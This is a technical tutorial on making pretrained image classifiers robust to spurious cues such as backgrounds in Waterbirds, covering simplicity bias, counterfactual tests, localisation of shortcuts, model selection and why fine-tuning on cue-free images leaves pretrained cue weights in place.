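# Making a pretrained image classifier robust to spurious cues: weight constraints, fine-tuning and last-layer retraining

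## What it means for a pretrained classifier to rely on a spurious cue

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and anything in the pictures that correlates with the label can help it fit them. A duck's bill and webbed feet are core features because they are part of what makes it a waterbird. The lake behind the duck appears in most photographs but isn't part of the bird, so it is a spurious cue, or shortcut. A classifier that relies on the lake can do well on those photographs but fail on a picture of a duck on a lawn.

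*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites pneumonia-recognition networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that if the task were to sort bird pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious. It also distinguishes the correlation, which is a property of the data, from the shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. To repair the model, we have to address the shortcut, because the correlation may be a fact about the world that nobody can change, such as waterbirds spending more time on water.

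### Waterbirds and the other test images

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images were made by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the wrong one.

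That gives four groups, each containing the examples that share a label and a cue value. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on a repair method, lists their sizes. The last column shows how well a rule based only on the background would do.

| Group | Training images | Share | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | all correct |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | all wrong |
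| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | all wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | all correct |

(Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers against the wrong groups, with 3,498 for waterbirds on water. The 95% rule and the 56 waterbirds on land settle the order given here.)

The background-only rule classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) correctly, so average accuracy is a poor indicator of which cues a classifier uses. The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

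Real networks fall between that rule and a proper bird classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and got 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On the training images it was perfect in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted those 56 without learning a rule that worked on new waterbirds on land, so training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The network evidently learns to use the background first, because when they stopped after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was already 93.8% while worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give.

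The 60.0% baseline depends on the training settings as well as the dataset. With different settings, *Mind the GAP* (2024), another paper on a repair method, reports 74.9% for the same kind of network, and Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.8%. A repair method that reaches 85% is therefore 25 points above the first baseline but only 10 to 11 points above the other two.

Such a network has two parts, and much of what follows depends on which of them causes the reliance on the spurious cue. The backbone turns an image into a vector of features, 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50. The last layer is a linear classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. With only 4,795 images, people rarely train a backbone from scratch. They usually start with pretraining, in which the network learns from a much larger collection such as ImageNet, and then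 use fine-tuning, which continues training from the pretrained weights on the task at hand. If W₀ is the pretrained weights and W is the fine-tuned weights, the weight update is ΔW = W − W₀.

Both stages normally use standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the weights that minimise the average loss over all training examples. Every example counts equally regardless of group, so waterbirds on land contribute about 1% of the average.

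Three other test beds recur in this literature.

- **CelebA** is a set of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the cue. Of 162,770 training images only 1,387 show blond men, and the network of Sagawa and colleagues scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Nobody planted this cue, which makes CelebA a useful check on Waterbirds.
- **CIFAR with boxes** comes from Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and they added to each a box of 3×3 pixels whose position gives away the class. In a version with 100 classes, the colour of the box carries the first digit of the label and its position the second. Because the box is artificial, an experimenter can remove it, move it or put it on the wrong picture, which makes counterfactual tests easy.
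- **Image pairs**, sometimes called Dominoes, join two pictures into one. In MNIST-CIFAR, one half is a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST digit collection and the other half a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. The digit serves as the cue and the vehicle as the core feature.

### Simplicity bias

The best-known explanation of why a network would rely on the background when the bird is in plain view comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Shah, Tamuly and colleagues created MNIST-CIFAR to study this question. In their version, the digit half and the vehicle half of each image both predict the label perfectly, because 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a truck. A network could use either half or both. To find out which, they shuffled one half at a time across the test images, so that it no longer matched the label, and measured the accuracy.

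In each of four standard architectures, shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling the vehicles left accuracy unchanged and the raw scores essentially the same. The vehicles were not too hard to learn, since a network that could use only the vehicle half reached 95.4% accuracy.

They also defined "simple" precisely, at least for artificial data. A feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes by that feature alone. One piece is enough when the positives lie on one side and the negatives on the other, but a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four. Given one straight-line feature and 249 banded ones, all fully predictive, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the straight-line feature. In another experiment, the simple feature was noisy and allowed at most 95% accuracy, while every banded feature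 allowed 100%. The networks still used the noisy feature, which left them with 5% error.

The obvious remedies did not help. Wider and deeper networks behaved the same way. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several independently trained networks, were slightly more accurate but still ignored every complex feature. Networks also ignored every complex feature after adversarial training, in which the training images carry small perturbations chosen to cause errors.

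This happens partly because each training example changes the weights in proportion to how badly the network currently handles it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) gives the intuition that examples the network already classifies well produce very small gradients, so training doesn't push it to find another feature for them. The feature it learns first therefore leaves little training signal for learning others.

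LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a two-layer network. The core feature in their model is a combination of two inputs, neither of which predicts the label alone, and the cue is a single third input. The weight on the cue grows exponentially fast. Once the network confidently classifies the examples that agree with the cue, learning slows down and the core feature stays suppressed. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 1 on agreeing examples and to 0 on conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the cue were absent. The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero. For a constant share, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature too but never unlearns the cue.

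Whether a classifier relies on a spurious cue also depends on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and its exceptions. "Go by the background" is a short rule, and with few images it has few exceptions to list. With more images the list grows, until a longer rule about birds gives a shorter description overall. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the order this account predicts.

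It is less certain how far these findings carry over to large modern classifiers. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly applied measures of simplicity bias to small models with low-dimensional inputs. Shah and colleagues also measured what the network's output depends on, not what its backbone contains, and the difference matters for anyone planning a repair. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on a variant of Waterbirds with no conflicting images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the same birds against plain grey, so the network had features for birds, but the background overrode them.

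They found limits to this on image pairs. When the digit predicted the label perfectly and the other half of the image was a CIFAR vehicle, they could not recover the vehicle from the features with high accuracy. When 1% or 5% of the training pairs conflicted with this pattern, they could recover it almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. Extreme simplicity bias, in which the network barely represents the core feature, seems to require both a near-perfect cue and a core feature that is much harder to learn than the cue.

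### A toy model with two weights

A model small enough to work through by hand makes the later arguments easier to check. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier compute

score = w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s

and predict the sign of the score. The core input x_c always equals y. The cue input x_s equals y when the cue agrees with the label, −y when it conflicts, and 0 when it is absent. The two inputs stand for what the backbone delivers and the two weights for the last layer. The pretrained weights are w_c = 0.5 and w_s = 5.

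The margin, y times the score, is positive exactly when the prediction is right. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), each example's gradient with respect to the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^margin).

| Image | x_s | Margin | Prediction | Strength of pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees | y | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 | right | 0.004 |
| Cue conflicts | −y | 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 | wrong | 0.989 |
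| Cue absent | 0 | 0.5 | right | 0.378 |

The classifier gets every conflicting image wrong, whatever its class. If the cue agrees with the class in 95% of images, as in Waterbirds, the classifier's accuracy is 95% on average and 0% on the worst group. It classifies every image without the cue correctly, even though w_s is ten times w_c, so testing only on such images would not reveal the problem. Conflicting images are classified correctly only when w_c exceeds w_s, which a repair can achieve by raising w_c, lowering w_s, or both.

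The toy model assumes that the cue has a larger weight than the core feature. Standard training from zero would never produce this with inputs of equal size, because the cue's weight would grow no faster than the core feature's. Suppose instead that the cue input has strength β^s, the core input has strength β^c, and the cue agrees with the label in a fraction α of the images. At zero weights, the average gradient update is then proportional to β^s(2α − 1) for w_s and to β^c for w_c. The cue's weight initially grows faster if β^s(2α − 1) > β^c. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns the cue faster early in training under the same condition. At α = 0.95, the cue has to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to meet it.

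The model also cannot memorise individual images, as the ResNet-50 did with its 56 waterbirds on land. Its core feature is always present and clean, which makes repairs that change only the last layer look more effective than they would be in a real network.

### Inherited cues and newly learned cues

A network can learn a spurious cue at either of two times, and a repair that helps in one case can do harm in the other.

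An inherited cue is already in the pretrained weights W₀. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on pictures with boxes, then fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes, and found that the networks could still rely on the box. In the toy model, fine-tuning has to reduce w_s from its starting value of 5.

A newly learned cue comes from the fine-tuning data. In the toy model, w_s starts at 0 and increases during fine-tuning because most of the new images have x_s = y, so the reliance is in the update ΔW. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) study this case in language models, where fine-tuning on a narrow task also taught the model an incidental trait of the examples, such as a political slant. They argue for preventing fine-tuning from adding reliance on the trait while keeping what the pretrained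 model had already learned about it, since the model may need that information for the task.

A rule that holds the weights near W₀ is a sensible precaution against a newly learned cue because it limits how far w_s can rise from 0, but it also keeps w_s near 5 when the cue is inherited.

Waterbirds can be an example of either case. A network pretrained only on ImageNet has not been trained on the labels "waterbird" and "landbird", so it cannot yet associate lakes with either label, though it very likely has features that respond to lakes. Fine-tuning on the skewed training set creates that association. The cue is then inherited by anyone who starts from the fine-tuned network and tries to correct it.

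Repairing a pretrained classifier that relies on a spurious cue should make its output stop depending on the cue, so that accuracy on images where the cue conflicts with the label comes close to accuracy on images where the two agree. The repair should also keep the useful pretrained features, which rules out any method that amounts to training from scratch. The data for the repair may also be limited. The Waterbirds validation set, which many repair methods use because its backgrounds are balanced within each class, has 1,199 images, while ImageNet supplied more than a million for pretraining.

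## Testing whether, and where, a network uses the cue

Anyone who plans to repair a classifier should run the same test on the same images before and after the repair. The first step is to measure accuracy per group, which requires test images labelled for the cue. The next is to make three separate edits to the test images: removing the cue, randomising it, and swapping the object for a random one while leaving the cue in place. Lubana and colleagues applied these edits to their box images. They call a network invariant to an edit if the edit doesn't raise its average loss.

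The numbers below are invented. They describe two classifiers on a ten-class task with a planted cue, such as CIFAR-10 with boxes. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Test images | Cue-reliant classifier | Cue-independent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the label | 98% | 76% |
| Cue conflicts with the label | 8% | 75% |
| Cue removed | 75% | 75% |
| Cue randomised | 17% | 75% |
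| Object randomised, cue kept | 90% | 10% |

When the object is randomised, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the class that the cue indicates. The cue-reliant classifier still gets 90% because it doesn't rely on the object, while the cue-independent classifier falls to chance. A randomised cue agrees with the label one time in ten, so the 17% is the weighted average of accuracy when they agree (98%) and when they disagree (8%): 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.

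Both classifiers are 75% accurate when the cue is removed. As in the toy model, an absent cue adds nothing to the score however large its weight is, so accuracy on cue-free images can't show whether a classifier relies on the cue. Two repairs that Lubana and colleagues compared gave accuracies of 75.7% and 74.1% without the box, but 23.6% and 73.4% with the box randomised.

With two classes, as in Waterbirds, a randomised background agrees with the label half the time, so a classifier that uses only the background still scores about 50%. Accuracy on the groups whose background conflicts with the label is therefore more informative than average accuracy on randomised backgrounds. However, those groups are often small. At 90% accuracy on 100 images, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so a measured 2-point gain from a repair may be noise.

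### Editing natural photographs

A lake is harder to remove from an image than a planted box, and a clumsy edit can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the cue. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this effect. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images.

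A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original images correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.3% when the objects were pasted onto different backgrounds from the same class, and to 76.3% when the backgrounds came from random classes. So about 14 points of the 20-point drop came from the editing and the loss of the original scene, and only 6 from the background's class. The measure of reliance on backgrounds is the difference in accuracy between same-class and random-class backgrounds. For a ResNet-50 trained only on images from the nine classes, this difference was 14.3 points.

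Removing the background has the same drawback, because a bird on solid black is unlike anything in the training set. For natural photographs, it is therefore safer to randomise the cue and compare the results with a same-class control.

Another test measures the classifier's accuracy on the object alone and on the cue alone, then subtracts the second from the first. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with small pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs. The cue was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The subtraction works well for the square, but the result is harder to interpret for the colour cast because no mask can separate a tint from the object it covers.

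They also tested saliency maps, which show the pixels the output is most sensitive to and are a popular shortcut for checking a repair. Training networks with a penalty that pushed these maps onto the object raised the share of the map on the object by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything except the object masked out improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with a smaller effect on the maps. A saliency map that has moved from the lake to the bird is therefore weak evidence that the predictions have changed.

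### Decodability and use

A network's features can contain a cue that has no effect on its predictions. In the toy model, setting w_s to 0 makes the output independent of the cue, but x_s can still be read from the features.

The usual way to look for such information is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some property from the network's internal values. The background is decodable if a probe can predict it. To find out whether the network uses the background, we have to change something and see whether the network's prediction changes. We can change the image, as in the counterfactual test, or the internal values. Activation patching does the latter by copying the values that one image produces at some layer into the network's computation on another image.

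| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Linear probe for the cue | Whether the features contain the cue |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | Whether the features contain enough core information |
| Counterfactual images | Whether the prediction depends on the cue |
| Activation patching | Whether the prediction depends on particular internal values |

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and patching on the same network and got conflicting results. The network was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, keeps a vector for each patch, and makes its prediction from one additional vector. They had fine-tuned it to count black shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the vector of a patch containing a shape, but patching that vector no longer changed the prediction. In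 the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate on such vectors, yet patching one could change the prediction from 1 to 2.

One clear mismatch in each direction is enough to show that a probe result can't establish whether a network relies on something, even though they patched only 20 pairs of images and counting shapes is very different from classifying birds. Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) make the same distinction in *Representation Is Not Reliance* for cues that nobody has identified yet. They use automated concept discovery to find candidate cues inside a network, and treat the cues' effect on predictions as a separate causal question.

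### How much core information the features hold

If the counterfactual test shows that a classifier relies on the background, the next thing to find out is whether its backbone has good features for birds at all. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, measured this by discarding the last layer and fitting a new one. They ran the backbone over held-out images with equal numbers from every group, and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting features. They repeated this ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The worst-group accuracy of the new classifier indicates how much core information a linear classifier can get out of the features. (The same procedure, used as a repair, is Deep Feature Reweighting.)

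The experiments compared standard training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss and needs group labels for the training set. "Early stopping" here means keeping the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images.

| Training method | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, retrained | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, retrained |
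|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69% | 91% | 44% | 89% |
| Group DRO, full training | 68% | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 91% | 90% | 91% | 91% |

The standard and group DRO networks differed by up to 47 points with their original last layers, but by at most 3 after those layers were retrained. Nearly all of group DRO's advantage was therefore in the last layer's weights, and the standard backbone's features contained about as much information about birds and hair as group DRO's. When training continued too long, group DRO lost all of its advantage on Waterbirds and about half of it on CelebA, but its features still contained that information.

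Much of that information was already in the pretrained backbone before any training on Waterbirds. An ImageNet backbone not trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights reached only 56%. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds is a poor benchmark for feature learning, particularly with large-scale pretraining. A good result for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds therefore might not carry over to images that look nothing like those in ImageNet.

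They also trained the new last layer to predict the cue instead of the label. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning did not make the background consistently easier or harder to decode, so a probe for the background would have revealed little about how the classifier's behaviour changed.

A low score on this test is harder to interpret than a high one. The backbone may lack the core feature, the balanced set may be too small to fit 2,048 weights, or the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Retraining also will not help if the original last layer already weights the features well. This was suspected for a set of chest X-rays in which the cue was a chest drain, a sign of treatment rather than disease.

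### Which parts of the network are at fault

Retraining the last layer divides the network into only two parts, that layer and everything before it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided the network into six blocks, with the last layer as the sixth, and asked how much each block contributes to the damage.

The experiment began with two networks, one trained on balanced ("clean") data and one on skewed data. In the skewed version of Waterbirds, the background matched the label in 127 of every 128 images. On balanced test images, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% after balanced training and 18.2% after skewed training. The aim was to explain this 16.1-point difference.

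To divide it up, they needed hybrid networks in which some blocks had learned from balanced data and others from skewed data. Swapping blocks between two finished networks would not do, because the blocks of a network adapt to one another during training. They trained the hybrids alongside an ordinary network instead:

1. Start two copies from the same weights.
2. Update one copy on a balanced batch, and the other on a skewed version of the same images.
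3. Copy the blocks that should learn from balanced data out of the first copy into the second.
4. Repeat until training ends.

The second copy ends up as the hybrid. All its blocks have had the same amount of training and have adapted to their neighbours along the way, so only the data differs. Reversing the roles of the two datasets gives the opposite hybrid. For the first k blocks, they then defined two measures:

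encoding = error(all blocks skewed) − error(first k balanced, rest skewed)

forgetting = error(first k skewed, rest balanced) − error(all blocks balanced)

Encoding is the damage that disappears when the early blocks are trained on balanced data. Forgetting is the damage that remains when the early blocks are trained on skewed data but everything after them is trained on balanced data. This table shows each additional block's share of the 16.1 points.

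| ResNet-18 on Waterbirds | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the cue | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Forgetting core features | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |

Encoding builds up gradually through the backbone, while forgetting happens almost entirely in the last two blocks. The forgetting figures imply that if all five backbone blocks learn from skewed data and only the last layer learns from balanced data, about 33% of the damage would remain, or roughly 5 of the 16 points. This prediction agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that a new last layer recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it also suggests that some of the damage is in the backbone.

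The encoding figures are for the opposite hybrid, with the backbone trained on balanced data and only the last layer on skewed data. This hybrid showed almost none of the damage. Changing the last layer can undo most of the damage, but that layer causes little damage itself unless the backbone has made the cue prominent.

Across four architectures and three datasets, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting. The location of the encoding varied much more, and no single block accounted for all the damage. A small vision transformer encoded a watermark mostly in its second and third blocks, whereas every architecture encoded gender in CelebA mostly in the fifth block. The dataset and the architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation.

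Tsoy and Konstantinov then tested whether these measures could help choose a repair. The measures helped predict which blocks would benefit from a higher or lower learning rate, or from being the only block left unfrozen, but not which would benefit from a change in weight decay. A general rule such as "fine-tune only the early layers" is therefore unlikely to work for every network and every cue.

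### How long a cue can still be removed during a prediction

The localisation study assigns responsibility for what happened in training. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) instead followed the cue through a single forward pass, the computation that turns one image into one prediction, to find out how deep into the network changing the internal values at the cue's location can still cancel its effect.

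For each image they made a matching version without the cue and ran both through the network. At a given layer, they took the values at the cue's location from the cue-free run, inserted them into the run on the original image, and let the rest of the network finish. If s is the score of the class that the network originally predicted, they defined

withdrawability = (s on original − s after replacement) / (s on original − s on cue-free image)

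A value of 1 means that the replacement had the same effect as removing the cue from the image, and 0 means that it had no effect. The cue is called "locked in" once this value drops below a threshold and stays there for several layers.

On Waterbirds, the median lock-in point was 61% of the way through a ResNet-50 and 57% of the way through a vision transformer. In 80% to 88% of the cases on Waterbirds and a dataset of cars, the cue's influence had started to spread to other locations before it locked in. Corrections before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best correction after it.

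Some of this spreading is inevitable, because each convolution mixes neighbouring locations and, in Waterbirds, the cue occupies the entire image except for the bird. After lock-in, changing the cue's original location is no longer enough to undo its effect, but the effect is not permanent. Retraining the last layer, which comes well after lock-in, still helps because it changes how the network weights the mixed features.

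Retraining the last layer may leave more of the cue's influence in place than worst-group accuracy suggests. Wang and Lu measured the distance between each network's output probabilities on the original image and on the cue-free image, divided by the same distance before any repair. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8% but lowered this ratio only from 0.89 to 0.61. (By this definition an unrepaired network should score 1, so the scale is rough.) The background still shifted the probabilities, but not far enough to cause as many errors. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure that remaining shift, which is a reason to run the counterfactual test as well.

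The paper's repair, Evidence Reset, picks a layer before lock-in separately for each image and replaces the values at the cue's location with a reconstruction from the surroundings. It reached 93.8% worst-group accuracy with a residual of 0.14, but it needs a mask showing where the cue is in every image it classifies, which most users won't have.

### More than one cue

All of these tests check for a cue that the tester already suspects. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, showed how much such tests can miss. They noticed that many training images of cardboard boxes in ImageNet's "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and that saliency maps for a ResNet-50 highlighted that area. Saliency maps are a reasonable way to find possible cues, but confirming that a network uses one requires editing the images. So they added a transparent watermark to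 every ImageNet validation image to create ImageNet-W.

With the watermark present, the ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The ordinary validation set could not have exposed this, because none of its carton images has the watermark. Larger models and models trained on more data did better, but all were still affected. CLIP, which learns from images and captions collected from the web, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons.

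Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car each agree with the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both conflict with it in only 0.25%. The table shows how far accuracy falls below its level on the training mix of groups when one or both cues conflict with the label. The repairs in the second and third rows used labels for the background only.

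| Method | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |

Group DRO reduced the drop from the background but more than doubled the drop from the other cue, so it would look like a success if we tested only for the background. Retraining the last layer changed both drops in the same directions, but by less. On ImageNet, training on images with altered backgrounds likewise slightly reduced the reliance on backgrounds but increased the carton class's gain from the watermark from 30 to 36 points.

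When both cues conflict, the drop can be much larger than the sum of the separate drops, as the last column of the table shows. With standard training, the separate drops are 14.6 and 11.3 points, but the combined drop is 68.5, because either cue can often make up for the loss of the other. Lubana and colleagues proved that a network that is exactly invariant to each of two edits must be invariant to both together, but this doesn't extend to networks that are only approximately invariant. So when there are several known cues, the test should include images on which all of them conflict at once, and a repair for one cue should be accompanied by tests for the others.

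### Choosing a model with group labels

A repair usually produces many candidate networks, from different settings and different points in training, and someone has to pick one. Picking the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set uses group labels, even if the training method did not.

Using group labels to choose a checkpoint can matter more than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained a network on CelebA with the loss reweighted by class, which requires no group labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 46% at the end of training, but 77% when they used group labels on the validation set to pick the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy there.

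Papers commonly use group labels to choose settings or checkpoints. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a method designed for training data without group labels, tunes its settings on a small validation set that has them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the checkpoint for every method it compares by worst-group accuracy. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it overstates what any of them would achieve for someone without group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that standard training is a strong baseline when tuned this way, so comparisons should tune it the same way.

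The ranking of methods can change when models are selected without group labels. In a CelebA comparison in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), where models from competing methods were selected by average validation accuracy, many methods that infer the groups did worse than standard training. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) proposes reporting the performance lost by choosing a model without group labels, which it calls the "Price of Unawareness". Someone who has no group labels should look for that number, or for results selected by average accuracy, before adopting a method. If group labels are available, some should be kept out of the selection and used only for a final test.

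Having cue labels doesn't guarantee choosing a good model, either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found only a fragile link between validation and test results on the Follicles dataset, even with the true cue labels. With labels from an automatic method, the link disappeared, and selecting a model by its validation results was about as good as picking one at random.

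## Fine-tuning the whole network on images without the cue

Fine-tuning a classifier on images without the background often fails to stop it from relying on the background. If every fine-tuning image shows a bird against plain grey, the lake cannot help the network classify those images, but the network may still use a lake when one appears in later images. The toy model shows why this happens.

### Why the cue's weight stays where it is

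For one image, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the cue's weight is

∂loss/∂w_s = −y·x_s / (1 + e^margin)

When the cue is absent, x_s = 0, so the loss doesn't depend on w_s. The gradient for w_s is therefore zero, whatever the weight's value, and gradient descent doesn't change it. The gradient for w_c is −1/(1 + e^margin), so every step raises w_c. Suppose training raises w_c from 0.5 to 3 and leaves w_s at 5.

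| Image | Margin before | Margin after | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | 0.5 | 3 | right |
| Cue agrees | 5.5 | 3 + 5 = 8 | right |
| Cue conflicts | −4.5 | 3 − 5 = −2 | wrong |

The average loss on the fine-tuning images falls from 0.47 to 0.05 and accuracy on them is 100%, but the classifier still gets every conflicting image wrong.

Longer training would eventually help in the toy model, because w_c has no upper limit, but its growth slows as the margin increases. With a learning rate of 0.01, w_c takes about 2,100 steps to reach 3 and about 15,000 to pass 5. If w_s had been 10, w_c would take more than two million steps to pass it.

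Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does act on w_s. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001, each step multiplies w_s by 1 − 0.000001. After 10,000 steps, w_s has shrunk by about 1%, from 5 to 4.95. By then w_c has reached about 4.6, which is still smaller than w_s, so the network still misclassifies conflicting images. Halving w_s would take almost 700,000 steps.

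Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers with the logistic loss. Let S be the subspace that the fine-tuning inputs span. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to

final weights = w* + (the part of the starting weights orthogonal to S)

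where w* lies in S and depends only on the fine-tuning data. The reason is that every gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so no update can leave S. In the toy model, S is the w_c direction and w_s is the part orthogonal to it. (The toy data have no minimum, since a larger w_c always lowers the loss, but w_s stays fixed for the same reason.)

By the theorem, the fine-tuning data determine how the classifier treats inputs inside S, the span of the cue-free images, and the pretrained weights determine how it treats inputs outside S. An image with the cue lies outside S, so the pretrained weights determine how the cue affects the classifier's output.

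### Shared weights in a deep network

In a deep network, the cue shares weights with other features. A filter that responds to the edge of a wing may also respond to the edge of a lake, so an update that improves the first response also changes the second. Fine-tuning on cue-free images therefore alters the network's response to the cue only as a side effect, and the loss does not favour a weaker response over a stronger one. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's terms, the loss on cue-free images rewards recovering forgotten core features but not undoing the encoding of the cue.

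*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases in pretrained networks tend to remain after fine-tuning, even when the new dataset does not contain them. In one of its examples, recounted by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a network was pretrained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not. The fine-tuned network remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture, unlike a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

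This kind of side effect should be larger when the weights move further, so the learning rate matters. It also raises the question of how to tell whether fine-tuning has reached a different solution or only a variant of the old one.

### Linear mode connectivity

A network has many sets of weights with low loss, which the literature calls modes. Linear mode connectivity is the property that the loss stays low along the straight line between two of them. For the pretrained weights W₀ and the fine-tuned weights W, the points on that line are

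W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W, with t between 0 and 1.

Each point is a network whose loss we can measure. *BUMP* (2026), a paper on this kind of interpolation, gives the usual definition of the loss barrier between two networks with about the same loss:

barrier = max over t of loss(W(t)) − ½·(loss(W₀) + loss(W))

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Whether it is depends on which images we use to measure the loss. We need images that contain a cue to learn whether fine-tuning has changed how the network uses it.

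A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden neurons, whose input weights are 1 and −1, can output max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the output the same. Halfway between the two networks, both weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every x. Researchers therefore usually reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before they look for a barrier. Finding the best order is computationally infeasible for large networks, so they use approximate methods that match the neurons layer by layer.

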